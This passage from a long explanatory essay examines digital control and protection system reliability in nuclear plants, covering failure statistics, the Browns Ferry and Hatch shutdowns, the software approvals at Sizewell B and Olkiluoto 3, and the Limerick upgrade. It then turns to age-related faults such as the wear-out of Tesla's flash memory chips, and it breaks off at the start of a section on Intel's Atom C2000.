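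Another reason for caution is that, with so few failures, one new or troublesome plant can change the national figures. According to the study's appendix, three of the eight failures in 2023 happened at Vogtle 3, a new reactor in Georgia that had not yet entered commercial service. Without them, the digital share for that year would be 3.5%. River Bend, a single-reactor plant in Louisiana, reported seven of the 43 failures.

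The study also used a larger database kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. The database covers smaller problems that plants don't have to report to the NRC. The analysts found 636 possible digital failures from 1997 to 2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 software, including 31 that involved both. More than half affected radiation monitors or the plant process computer, which gathers data for the operators. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) warn against treating the most frequent failures as the most dangerous, since many of these systems only monitor the plant.

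Digital failures recorded in the industry database peaked at 57 in 2001 and fell to two in 2023. The NRC study suggests that better design and maintenance may have contributed to the decline. However, the regulator's records contain eight digital failures for 2023, and the industry database should contain at least as many because it is meant to include smaller problems too. At least part of the decline probably reflects how plants record and label events.

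Liu and colleagues also report that the database has no known cause for 433 of the 489 hardware failures and 109 of the 178 software failures. A plant may replace a faulty processor card and return to work without finding out why it failed. This is reasonable if the old card wore out, but risky if the new one has the same design fault.

Neither source can provide a failure rate for digital components, because nobody has consistently recorded how many are installed, how long they have run or how often they had to act. For example, ten failures in a year would be a poor record for 100 controllers but a good one for 10,000. The keyword search may also have missed reports that used other words, and the analysts had to judge borderline cases themselves.

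### Faults shared between channels

An earlier count by Brookhaven National Laboratory, summarised in the NRC study, searched reports from January 2005 to early May 2016, examined 618 of them and found 97 digital failures. This is about 8.6 a year, compared with 5.4 a year in the later study. The drop is mildly encouraging because plants were installing more digital equipment over this time, but the two teams used different search terms and may have defined digital failures differently.

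Brookhaven classed 18 of the 97 as possible or confirmed common-cause failures. At Palo Verde 2 in 2005, a hardware failure in the computers that calculate how close the core is to its limits could have affected several redundant channels. At Oconee 2 in 2011, valves that should seal off the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material after an accident, failed to close because of an incorrect torque value.

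Brookhaven's figure of 18 out of 97, or 19%, is not directly comparable with the beta values used to calculate common-cause failures. Beta is the fraction of one channel's failures that disable the whole group, whereas Brookhaven counted events of many kinds, including some in which a shared failure was only possible. The true beta could be much lower than 19%.

EPRI, the power industry's research body, looked at 322 digital events from 1987 to 2006. Of the 49 in safety systems, 27 involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel. None disabled a whole safety system. The software fault that came closest to doing so was in an automatic self-test meant to make the system more reliable. Under certain conditions, it could have blocked the signals that start emergency water injection, though operators could still have started the injection by hand.

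This record is reassuring, but protection systems rarely have to act, so a shared defect has had few chances to matter. Even if the safety systems had faced 1,000 real demands in those 20 years and never failed, the arithmetic used earlier for flight software would support a claim of no better than about three failures per 1,000 demands. That is well short of what regulators expect of a protection system.

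### Browns Ferry, 2006: too much network traffic

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps, which push water through the core, stopped at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling-water reactor in Alabama. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) reports that the controllers for both pumps' electronic speed drives had stopped responding. The controller for the plant's water-purification equipment had also stopped responding, even though it had two redundant processors.

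Losing the pumps left the reactor at high power with low water flow, a state operators normally avoid. Steam bubbles in the core reduce its power, and lower power produces fewer bubbles, so the power rises again. With too little water flowing, these swings can grow. The plant's procedures therefore required the operators to shut down the reactor by hand. According to the NRC's letter to Congress (2007), they did so from 40% power, and all the safety systems worked as designed.

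The controllers shared an Ethernet network, the same technology that connects office computers. Some messages on such a network go to every device, and each device has to spend time reading them, even if they are meant for another. The Browns Ferry network ran at 10 megabits a second, which is fast enough to carry almost 15,000 of the shortest messages a second. At that rate, a controller would have about 67 microseconds to deal with each one. Tests at the plant confirmed that heavy traffic could make the pump controllers fail, and that the existing network could carry that much traffic.

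Nobody established where the traffic came from. The water-purification controller might have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or another device might have overloaded all the controllers. Information from the purification controller's manufacturer pointed to the second explanation. The NRC ruled out an outside attack because the network had no connection beyond the plant and nobody could reach the controllers remotely.

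Staff restarted the drives by switching the controllers off and on, as the owner of a frozen laptop would. But before restarting the reactor, they disconnected the drives from the network, and they did the same at Unit 2. The plant later developed and installed firewalls to limit the traffic reaching the controllers. Like the A320's return to older software, these changes dealt with the weakness even though its trigger remained unknown.

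This was a common-cause failure in equipment that the NRC does not class as safety-related. The two pumps had separate drives, but one network could disable both. NRC rules require that failures in other systems not stop a safety system from working. The separation between safety systems and other systems worked at Browns Ferry, but it does not prevent control systems from disabling one another.

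A European review summarised by the NRC describes similar weaknesses elsewhere. In two events, overloaded processors caused operators' screens to go blank. In a third, a failed communication hub prevented a backup processor from taking over, and the turbine tripped. The review also mentions a plant that discovered, years after installation, that relays controlling its emergency diesel generators contained software. Until then, the plant probably had not checked the relays for software faults.

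### Hatch, 2008: an update on an office computer

In *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Krebs (2008) reports that the shutdown of Hatch 2 in Georgia on 7 March 2008 started when an engineer updated the software on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronize the data on both. When the computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system too.

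The reactor was at full power when it lost its normal supply of feedwater at 2:46 p.m., and the water level began to fall. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) gives the levels relative to a reference point on the instruments.

| Water level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches (8 cm) above | The protection system tripped the reactor |
| 35 inches (89 cm) below | Two backup systems started pumping water in |
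| About 60 inches (1.5 m) below | The level reached its lowest point and recovered |
| About 150 inches (3.8 m) below | The top of the fuel, which stayed covered |

All the control rods went in, and about 90 inches (2.3 m) of water remained above the fuel. The flow from one of the backup systems rose and fell until operators took manual control.

The two accounts differ on whether the trip was needless. Krebs writes that the safety systems wrongly treated missing data as a drop in the water level. The NRC report, filed the same afternoon, records a real drop and an actual loss of feedwater, though the cause was still under investigation. The most likely explanation is that the reset data made a control system cut off the water, and the protection system then responded correctly. If so, the fault was in the connection between the two networks.

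Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, told Krebs that its technicians had already found the two-way connection between the networks while looking for security weaknesses, but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that restarting one computer would reset the other. Staff later physically removed the network connections between the affected machines.

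### The price of a day without power

The shutdown at Hatch lasted 48 hours. The lost revenue from an outage is the plant's output multiplied by its length and the price of electricity. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that is off for one day, at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, this gives

1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

| Assumed price per megawatt-hour | Revenue lost in one day |
|---|---|
| $25 | $600,000 |
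| $40 | $960,000 |
| $100 | $2.4 million |
| $200 | $4.8 million |

The first two prices might apply on an ordinary day and the last during a heatwave, when other plants are running at full capacity. Joe Weiss, a control-system consultant quoted by Krebs, estimated that replacement power cost about $1 million a day. Lost revenue and replacement power are usually two ways of measuring the same loss. A shutdown saves little on wages or maintenance, but the plant can burn the saved fuel later.

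Tofino Security's *Case Profile* estimates that Browns Ferry lost $600,000 in revenue over two days. That is only $11 per megawatt-hour for a reactor of about 1,100 megawatts, so the estimate is probably too low. Tofino sells equipment for protecting control networks, so it had no obvious reason to understate the cost.

These sums are small for the industry as a whole. If each of the 19 digital trips from 2016 to 2023 had stopped a 1,000-megawatt reactor for two days, the total at $40 per megawatt-hour would be about $36 million, or less than $5 million a year nationwide. Intel's Pentium fault cost 13 times that estimate. In terms of money alone, these shutdowns do not show that reliability matters more in nuclear plants than in personal computers.

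Weiss thought the money mattered less than the unnecessary demand that each automatic shutdown places on the safety systems. At Hatch, the backup pumps kept the fuel covered, but one of them needed an operator's help. To use invented figures, if one shutdown in 100,000 led to damaged fuel and such an accident cost $10 billion, the expected accident cost of each shutdown would be $100,000, about a tenth of a day's lost revenue. If the risk were one in 10,000, the expected accident cost would about equal a day's lost revenue.

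### How one accident would charge every owner

US law spreads the cost of a nuclear accident across the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy private insurance against harm to the public, currently $500 million per site. If claims exceed that amount, the owners of all large reactors share the rest. Congress added this shared coverage in 1975.

Each owner's share is limited to about $158 million per reactor for one accident, plus up to 5% for legal costs, and to about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, the shared layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Suppose an accident caused $3.5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and each reactor's share of the remaining $3 billion would be

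$3 billion / 95 ≈ $32 million

A company with 20 reactors would owe about $630 million, spread over two years because of the yearly limit, even if all 20 had run perfectly. If the damage exceeded both layers, Congress would have to decide how to compensate people for the rest.

The industry has never had to pay into the shared layer. The worst US accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer covered. This insurance did not cover the cleanup of the damaged reactor, which cost about $1 billion, because it covers only harm to the public.

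The arrangement gives each owner a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants. Airlines, by contrast, aren't billed for each other's crashes. After Three Mile Island, the US industry also founded INPO to inspect its members' plants and share lessons from failures. The database of 636 possible digital failures grew out of that work.

### How distrust spreads between plants

The best evidence that a nuclear accident damages trust in other plants comes from accidents that chips and software did not cause. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators. The accident at Three Mile Island was closer to a control-system failure. A valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light that indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. This was a mistake in the design of the instruments and did not involve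 software.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was shut for refuelling at the time of the accident and did not restart until October 1985. At 800 megawatts and $40 per megawatt-hour, six and a half years of lost output would be worth about $1.8 billion, roughly 1,000 times the cost of a two-day outage. The NRC also had the owners of other reactors from the same manufacturer shut them down, or keep them shut, until they had made changes. These shutdowns were partly a response to a known technical risk, since the reactors had a similar design, so distrust does not fully explain them.

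The Fukushima accident led to reactor shutdowns far from the plant. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in April 2023, although no German plant faced a comparable tsunami. Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the accident, which sped up and hardened a policy that already had wide support. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. None was running by May 2012, and 14 had restarted by the end of 2024.

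Opinion polls are less consistent. WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling companies, surveyed people in 47 countries soon after Fukushima. Support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% before the accident to 49%, and opposition had risen from 32% to 43%. But the pre-accident figures are less reliable because people were asked after the accident to recall their earlier views. Gallup, a separate company, asked Americans the same question just before the accident and again a year later, and found 57% in favour both times.

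A serious accident caused by software could spread distrust to other plants, especially those using the same protection program. Regulators would have good reason to shut all of those plants until engineers had found the fault, much as aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Plants with different software might avoid the shutdown but still suffer from public alarm. This forecast is plausible, but no accident has tested it.

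The smaller digital failures had milder effects. After Browns Ferry, the NRC sent a notice to the operators of all US power reactors but required no action. Two members of Congress asked whether the plant had suffered a cyberattack and whether other plants were vulnerable, and the NRC replied that it was already writing stricter rules on computer security. Krebs linked the Hatch shutdown to wider fears that hackers could reach the power grid. Both incidents brought more scrutiny to other plants' networks, but neither led regulators to close another reactor.

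## How reactor protection software is approved: Sizewell B and Olkiluoto 3

Before a reactor starts up, its regulator must decide how far to trust the computers that would shut it down in an emergency. At Sizewell B in Britain, the operator claimed only modest reliability for its protection software and backed it up with a second system that had no software. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, regulators objected to the design of the control and protection systems after construction had started, when changes were much harder to make.

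### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, began operating in 1995. Its primary protection system uses computers in four redundant channels, any two of which can trip the reactor. Among other things, the computers monitor the flow of neutrons and check for misaligned control rods (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). A secondary protection system, also with four channels, uses hardwired circuits. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones.

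*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group's report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, gives the targets. The primary system was to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and the simpler secondary system no more than once in 10,000. The table below uses invented frequencies to show why the secondary system could ignore rare faults.

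| How often the plant fault occurs | Protection | Average time between faults with no automatic shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | Primary only | 1,000 years |
| Once a year | Both systems | 10 million years |
| Once in 10,000 years | Primary only | 10 million years |

The middle row assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is more plausible for a computer and a set of hardwired circuits than for two programs.

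### Why the claim for software stopped at 1 in 10,000

British practice already limited the reliability claimed for any redundant system without diversity to one failure in 100,000 demands. In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate set a stricter limit for software, one failure in 10,000 demands. All four channels at Sizewell B ran the same program and so shared its faults. The inspectors also judged that no available technique could justify a stronger claim. Mathematical proof might have helped, but they thought the methods of the time were not ready for industrial use.

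The limit is on what the evidence can show, and the program itself may be far more reliable. Sizewell B needed its software to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, which left a tenfold margin for mistakes in the assessment.

Even one in 1,000 took a great deal of work to justify. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate demanded excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing. Nuclear Electric, which was building the plant, put about as much effort into its independent assessment as the supplier had into developing the system. In the defence industry, such assessments might take a few percent of the development budget. Littlewood and colleagues called the British experience very expensive for the rather modest reliability the regulator finally accepted.

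The assessment did not satisfy everyone. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that in January 1993 the British Computer Society told the inspectorate it was unsatisfactory to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. The society found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, and suggested upgrading the secondary system. Nuclear Electric's Roy White replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. That answer is convincing for common faults, because the hardwired system also covers them. For rare faults the reactor has only the program, so safety depends on it being unlikely that the software fails when a rare fault occurs.

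### Checking the code and the installed program

The assessment included static analysis, in which engineers examine a program without running it. They used a tool called MALPAS, which works on a mathematical translation of the source code. It can find simple mistakes, such as reading a variable before it has a value. It can also work out the exact conditions under which the program produces each output, so that analysts can compare them with the specification.

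Suppose the specification requires a trip when the pressure reaches 160 units, but the programmer wrote "pressure > 160". A tester who tried 150 and 170 would see nothing wrong. The analysis would show that the program trips only above 160, while the specification also requires a trip at exactly 160.

*The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes work done after the program was written. This made the analysis harder because the analysts had to take the program largely as they found it. Most of it was in PL/M-86, an Intel language, and had to be translated for the analysis tool. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this translation takes a long time and can introduce errors. The tools of the 1990s were also designed for programs that do one thing at a time, and they needed a lot of manual work to handle even simple tasks running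 side by side.

A fault could also enter when the compiler translated the source code or when technicians loaded the result into memory chips. Nuclear Electric's engineers therefore checked that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code. They worked backwards from the machine instructions, so they did not have to trust the compiler.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, experience at Sizewell B suggested that experts reading code can be very effective at finding faults, though some kinds of fault are very hard to find this way. They also cite evidence that machine-assisted proofs reveal discrepancies between a design and its specification whenever anyone attempts them. The method is still used in Britain, where the engineering company Atkins was to apply MALPAS to the protection software for Hinkley Point C in the largest formal proof yet made with the tool, according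 to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020).

### Forty-six thousand demands without a failure

The most direct evidence of reliability comes from simulating emergencies and counting failures. The calculation is the one used for flight software, with demands in place of hours. If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, the chance that it handles n in a row is

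(1 − p)ⁿ

For 99% confidence, this chance must be no more than 1%, which gives

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

Each simulated emergency at Sizewell B took about five minutes, so the testing time is easy to work out for a single test rig.

| Failure probability to demonstrate | Demands without a failure | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
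| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

These tests are feasible because a protection system acts rarely and has a less strict target than flight software, which would need 342,000 years of testing. If the testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, the number of demands in the middle row rises to about 66,000.

Assessors and the regulator first accepted the Sizewell B software based on the quality of its development, analysis of its code and a programme of dynamic tests. Some specialists thought that tests chosen to match real emergencies would have given more confidence in the claim that the software would fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands. *Stopping rules for operational testing of safety-critical software* describes what seems to be the same case, in which the utility volunteered a statistical demonstration that the regulator had not required for the licence. Engineers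 eventually ran the final version through 5,000 simulated demands, which is slightly more than enough to support the claim if there are no failures.

The method also suits less critical equipment. At Dungeness B, an older British plant, engineers ran 395 tests on a data processing and control system without a failure. By the same formula, this gives 98% confidence that the system fails less than once in 100 demands.

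### Why "representative" is the hard word

The formula holds only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones, both in what happens and in how often. In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) point out that each test must be something the plant could produce, and that the mix of tests must also match the mix of real demands.

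Suppose 5% of real demands come from small pipe breaks, and the software mishandles 1% of those. It then fails on one demand in 2,000, which is five times the limit of one in 10,000. A test of 46,000 demands with the right mix would include 2,300 pipe breaks and almost certainly expose the fault. But if the testers thought pipe breaks were much rarer and made them only 0.1% of the demands, the test would include just 46, and the faulty software would have a 63% chance of passing.

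Getting the mix of test cases right is hard because serious emergencies hardly ever happen, so testers have to rely on models of the plant. They must also judge every result correctly, as they must with simulated flights.

The worst omissions are conditions that nobody thought possible. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused software from Ariane 4 and failed when it met flight conditions the software wasn't designed for. Simulating more Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the problem.

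### The objection to Olkiluoto 3

In 2005, Olkiluoto 3 became the first EPR to start construction. The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor designed by the French company AREVA. In November 2009, ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* stated that the French, British and Finnish regulators had all raised broadly similar issues about the EPR's control and instrumentation systems.

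They complained of "a high degree of complex interconnectivity between the control and safety systems", according to World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems*. A protection system has to work when the control system has failed, so the two should not share a cause of failure. Suppose a control system fails dangerously once in ten years and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together about once in 100,000 years. If 1% of the control failures also disable the protection system, both fail together about once in 1,000 years.

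AREVA's *Communication from nuclear safety authorities* (2009) replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety and that the company was adapting the design to each country's standards. The standards did differ. Finland's regulator, STUK, wanted an extensive hardwired backup, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International. Flamanville had a simpler hardwired shutdown system, and France's regulator, ASN, apparently doubted that it needed a more complex one. In Britain, the designers agreed to add a safety system without computers and to restrict the signals that less important systems could send to the protection system.

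The British regulator, now called ONR, also asked the designers to justify the reliability they claimed for the two protection systems, both separately and together. Multiplying the separate figures would give the right combined figure only if the systems shared no cause of failure.

### How much of the delay came from the control systems?

Olkiluoto 3 was due to open in 2009 but did not begin regular production until April 2023. The original contract had a fixed price of €3 billion, and the final cost was around €11 billion. No public accounting divides the overrun by cause, but the dates limit how much of it the control systems could have caused.

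| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Construction starts, with opening planned for 2009 |
| Late 2008 | Expected opening has already slipped to 2012 |
| December 2008 | STUK first raises queries about the control systems |
| November 2009 | Joint statement by the three regulators |
| 2014 | STUK approves the overall architecture |
| April 2023 | Regular electricity production begins |

The first three years of delay came before the dispute and had other causes, including poor concrete in the foundations and coolant pipes that the manufacturer had to remake. The control systems probably did delay the project in the middle years. STUK approved the architecture more than five years after its first queries, and in 2012 the owner, TVO, gave automation engineering as one of the reasons for a further delay. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Olkiluoto I&C architecture* reports that even in 2014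 STUK wanted more evidence that the digital systems and their backups were independent.

Nine more years passed before the plant opened. Detailed design and testing of the control systems took up some of that time, but cracked feedwater pumps caused the last delay, in 2022. Problems often overlapped, so fixing the control systems sooner might not have opened the plant sooner.

A 1,600-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time would earn about €500 million a year at €40 per megawatt-hour. If the control systems alone delayed the plant by two years, the lost sales would be about €1 billion. That is a fraction of the overrun, though it excludes interest and site wages.

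The timing of the objection seems to explain the cost better than the demand for independence itself, which AREVA also had to meet in Britain before any concrete was poured. British and US regulators require such studies before construction begins, when a change means redrawing plans. At Olkiluoto, engineers had to change a design while contractors were building it.

### US policy and the Limerick upgrade

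In 1993 the NRC set its basic policy on common-cause failure in digital protection systems. Applicants must assume that a shared software fault disables the protection system, then analyze each accident in the plant's safety analysis using realistic assumptions. If the fault would remove a protection the plant needs, they must provide a different way to do the same job. This backup can have a lower safety grade if its quality is good enough. The control room also needs separate displays and manual controls.

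In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners added a second route, which lets an applicant use a risk analysis to argue that a shared fault is too unlikely, or too mild in its effects, to need a full backup. In some cases, the plant may not need a diverse automatic backup. The rules could change again. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026 to revise reactor licensing generally.

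The main recent test of US practice is the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, which has two boiling-water reactors. In January 2026 the NRC allowed its owner, Constellation, to replace several analogue safety systems with one digital plant protection system. The NRC called Limerick the first operating plant allowed to make a major retrofit of this kind. The Oconee plant in South Carolina had replaced its analogue protection equipment with digital channels years earlier, so "first" refers to combining several systems into one.

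Combining systems reduces equipment and maintenance, but one software fault can then disable more functions. NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) shows that the plant keeps a separate system for controlling the nuclear reaction, though the approval lowers that system's classification to non-safety-related. Constellation must finish testing critical hardware against earthquakes, heat and electrical interference before the first reactor restarts with the new system.

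The review took 39 months. Constellation applied in September 2022 and supplemented its application with 30 letters, one of which replaced the entire original application because the original had mistakenly disclosed confidential information. The company applied eight months before the new policy, so the case provides little evidence of whether the risk-based route is faster.

Constellation (2026) puts the project's cost at $167 million. The US Department of Energy agreed in 2021 to contribute $50 million, according to Nuclear News' *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*. By the earlier estimate, a two-day shutdown costs a 1,000-megawatt reactor about $1.9 million in sales, so the new system would have to prevent around 87 such shutdowns to pay for itself from those sales alone. The savings must therefore come mainly from cheaper maintenance, fewer manual tests and no longer having to find scarce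 parts for old equipment. If these savings came to $10 million a year, a 39-month wait would cost about $32 million, a fifth of the project's price.

### Do strict rules keep old equipment in service?

Suppliers and plant owners complain that approval is so slow and uncertain that plants keep analogue equipment for longer than they should. The history partly supports them. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) found no insurmountable barriers to digital systems in US plants, but listed case-by-case licensing as one of the main issues to settle. Almost thirty years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that much of the US fleet still relies on analogue controls. But slow approval isn't the only possible reason. An owner who expects a plant to close in ten years has little reason to spend $167 million on it, even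 if approval is quick.

The industry's technical argument is that well-designed systems hardly ever suffer a shared software failure. Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues, in *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, report that processors in AREVA's Teleperm XS protection system, the type used at Oconee and Olkiluoto 3, ran for 250 million hours without one. The processors had fewer than 20 hardware failures, or less than 80 FIT. All four researchers worked for AREVA, which sold the system, but they give specific reasons for the record. The program follows the same path in every cycle, whether or not the reactor is running normally. The load on the network never changes, so a flood of messages like the one that stopped the pumps at Browns Ferry could not build up.

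That record of 250 million hours is weaker evidence than it appears. Many processors run side by side in each plant, and a shared fault would disable them together, so hours of plant operation are a better measure. If the 60 or so reactors with the system had each used it for ten years, they would have logged about 5 million hours. With no failures, this supports a claim of about one shared failure per plant in 200 years. Most of those hours were also uneventful, so they tested the operating system far more than the trip functions. Enzinna and colleagues partly accept this point, using the record only for the operating system and expert judgement for the rest.

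For a simple trip on one measurement, that judgement gave a failure probability of one in 100,000, assuming that all channels running the same software fail together. This is ten times better than the British limit. Whether replacing analogue equipment makes a plant safer depends on which figure is used.

The table below shows a rough calculation. The analogue system has four channels, each with a 0.0016 chance of a hidden failure, the figure calculated earlier for tests every three months. Of these failures, 5% disable all four channels. The digital system checks itself continuously and is assumed to detect 90% of its hardware failures immediately.

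| System | From hardware | From software | Total per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Digital, software at the British limit | 0.8 | 10 | About 11 |
| Digital, software at AREVA's estimate | 0.8 | 1 | About 2 |

By AREVA's figure, the upgrade makes the protection system about four times more reliable, so a regulator who delays it keeps a less reliable system in service. By the British figure, the upgrade makes the system slightly less reliable. Testing can't easily settle which figure is right, because showing a failure rate of one in 100,000 demands would take 460,000 representative tests.

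### Is a diverse backup worth its complexity?

An independent backup makes this disagreement much less important. The hundredfold improvement calculated earlier for such a backup would cut the digital totals in the table to about 0.1 and 0.02 per 100,000, both far below the analogue system's 8. The plant would get the benefits of self-checking without relying on an estimate that nobody can confirm.

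The backup also needs its own tests and spare parts, and it can trip the reactor needlessly. If it did so once in 50 years, at $1.9 million each time, the average cost would be about $40,000 a year, much less than the cost of buying and maintaining it. To estimate the savings, suppose the plant needs a trip once a year and a failure to trip always leads to a $10 billion accident. The backup then saves about $1 million a year if the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, but only $100,000 if it fails once in 100,000. Both savings are overestimates, because operators can often shut down the reactor by hand.

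On those numbers, a simple backup for the most common emergencies looks worthwhile, but a second full-size protection system may not be. Sizewell B's design fits this well, since its hardwired system covers only the more likely faults.

The case for a second computer system is weaker. Littlewood and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that diverse software makes a system little more than ten times as reliable, however good the two programs look separately. Comparing the results of diverse programs can also be very complicated. Oak Ridge National Laboratory notes that diversity is hard to maintain within digital systems, and that hardware design errors, faulty installation and wrong trip settings can defeat redundant equipment of any kind. For example, if a technician enters the same wrong pressure limit into both systems, neither will trip at the correct pressure.

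Updates can also introduce new faults, and two different programs need two sets of updates. Enzinna and colleagues cite a finding that about 36% of failures in general digital equipment came from maintenance and updates after installation. A hardwired circuit that compares one pressure with one limit has no software to update, and an engineer can check its whole design on a single page.

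## Chips and counters that fail with age

Some faults appear only after months or years of running, so even weeks of simulated emergencies, like those at Sizewell B, are too short to reveal them. The memory chip in some Tesla touchscreen computers could wear out in five or six years. A clock circuit in Intel's Atom C2000 processors became more likely to fail from about the third year of use. On the Boeing 787, a counter could shut off the generators after 248 days of continuous power. Few phone owners would encounter such faults, because they restart and replace their phones too often.

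### How constant logging wore out Tesla's memory chips

A flash memory cell stores data as electric charge behind a thin layer of insulation. Erasing the cell forces charge through the insulation and damages it slightly. After enough cycles of writing and erasing, the cell no longer holds its charge reliably. Tesla fitted an 8-gigabyte flash chip made by Hynix to Model S and Model X cars built between 2012 and early 2018. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-035* (2021) gives the chip's rating as 3,000 cycles.

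A controller inside the chip spreads the writing over all the cells so that none wears out early. In a letter to the US road safety regulator, Tesla (2021) described 1.4 cycles a day as reasonable average use. The expected life is then

3,000 / 1.4 ≈ 2,140 days

or just under six years. At that rate, an 8-gigabyte chip writes about 11 gigabytes a day, much more data than the car's software produced. In InsideEVs' *Tesla Cars Have A Memory Problem That May Cost You A Lot*, a repairer named Jason Hughes put the logs, the computer's running record of its own activity, at hundreds of megabytes a day.

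Part of the difference comes from the way flash erases data. The chip can write small pieces of data but can erase only a large block at a time. Before reusing a block, the controller must copy out any data the car still uses. Suppose 90% of each block is still in use. To make room for 10 megabytes of new logs, the controller must erase 100 megabytes of blocks and rewrite the other 90 megabytes, so the chip writes ten times as much data as the software sent. If only half of each block were in use, the chip would write twice as much as the software sent.

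A nearly full chip therefore wears out much faster. Hughes said Tesla's firmware had grown from about 300 megabytes to 1 gigabyte, and that stored maps and music took up more of the space. He had been warning Tesla about the logging since late 2015. Robert Cotran, another repairer, suggested that Tesla's software teams had each added logs without accounting for what the others were writing.

Every affected car had this mismatch between chip and software, so the fault was systematic, although it looked like random wear. The same was true of the voltage fault in Intel's desktop chips.

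It is unclear how fast a typical car wore out its chip. Tuxera, which sells file-storage software, reports that Tesla had described normal use as 0.7 cycles a day, a rate at which the chip would last 11 or 12 years, and had expected only the heaviest 5% of users to reach 1.5. The failures fit the estimate of 0.7 better. By July 2020, between 14% and 17% of the computers in Model S cars from 2012 to 2015 had failed. Those cars were five to eight years old, so if they had averaged 1.4 cycles a day, about half or more of their chips should have failed by then.

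### Defect or normal wear?

When the chip wore out, the touchscreen went black. The driver lost the rear-view camera and the controls for demisting and defrosting the windscreen, and could also lose the sounds for the turn signals and the Autopilot driver-assistance system. According to Tesla's recall report, the exterior turn signals could stop working too.

In January 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla to recall about 158,000 cars. NHTSA (2021) argued that five or six years was too short a life for a part that provides safety functions, since the average car on US roads was about 12 years old. Tesla forecast that nearly all of the chips would fail by 2028.

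Tesla replied that the chip met an industry-standard rating and that wear is not a defect. It compared the chip to brakes, lights and tyres, and cited a 1975 court ruling that parts are not defective merely because they fail with age. It also said that making complex electronics last as long as a car was economically infeasible, and that the failures had caused no accidents or injuries. Tesla nevertheless agreed to recall 134,951 cars, a total that excluded those that had already received a newer computer.

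NHTSA had the better argument about the car, although Tesla was right that the chip performed as rated. Brake pads also wear out, but they are cheap and garages check them routinely. Owners had no warning about the chip until a software update in late 2020, and a new computer cost $1,800 or more. Testing the chip against its rating could not have revealed the problem, because 3,000 cycles would be enough in a device that wrote less data.

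The infeasibility argument is also weak. Tesla's replacement chip has 64 gigabytes, so the same amount of writing would wear each cell an eighth as fast. If the new chip is also rated for 3,000 cycles, it would last about 47 years at the rate of writing given in Tesla's letter. A chip that size may have been too expensive in 2012, but Tesla could have written fewer logs at very little cost.

Software updates in 2020 made the failure less dangerous. In cars with the updates, the camera keeps working after the chip wears out, and the heating defaults to 22°C and clears the windscreen. Most drivers also get a warning one to six months ahead. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, lists 15,949 reported incidents and no crashes or injuries. The incidents included 4,746 replacements outside warranty, which at $1,800 each would have cost owners about $8.5 million. Tesla promised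 to refund these owners.

### The clock that stopped in Intel's Atom C2000

Tesla could read how worn each chip was and first repair the cars with the most worn chips, while owners of equipment with Intel's Atom C2000 had no such measurement.

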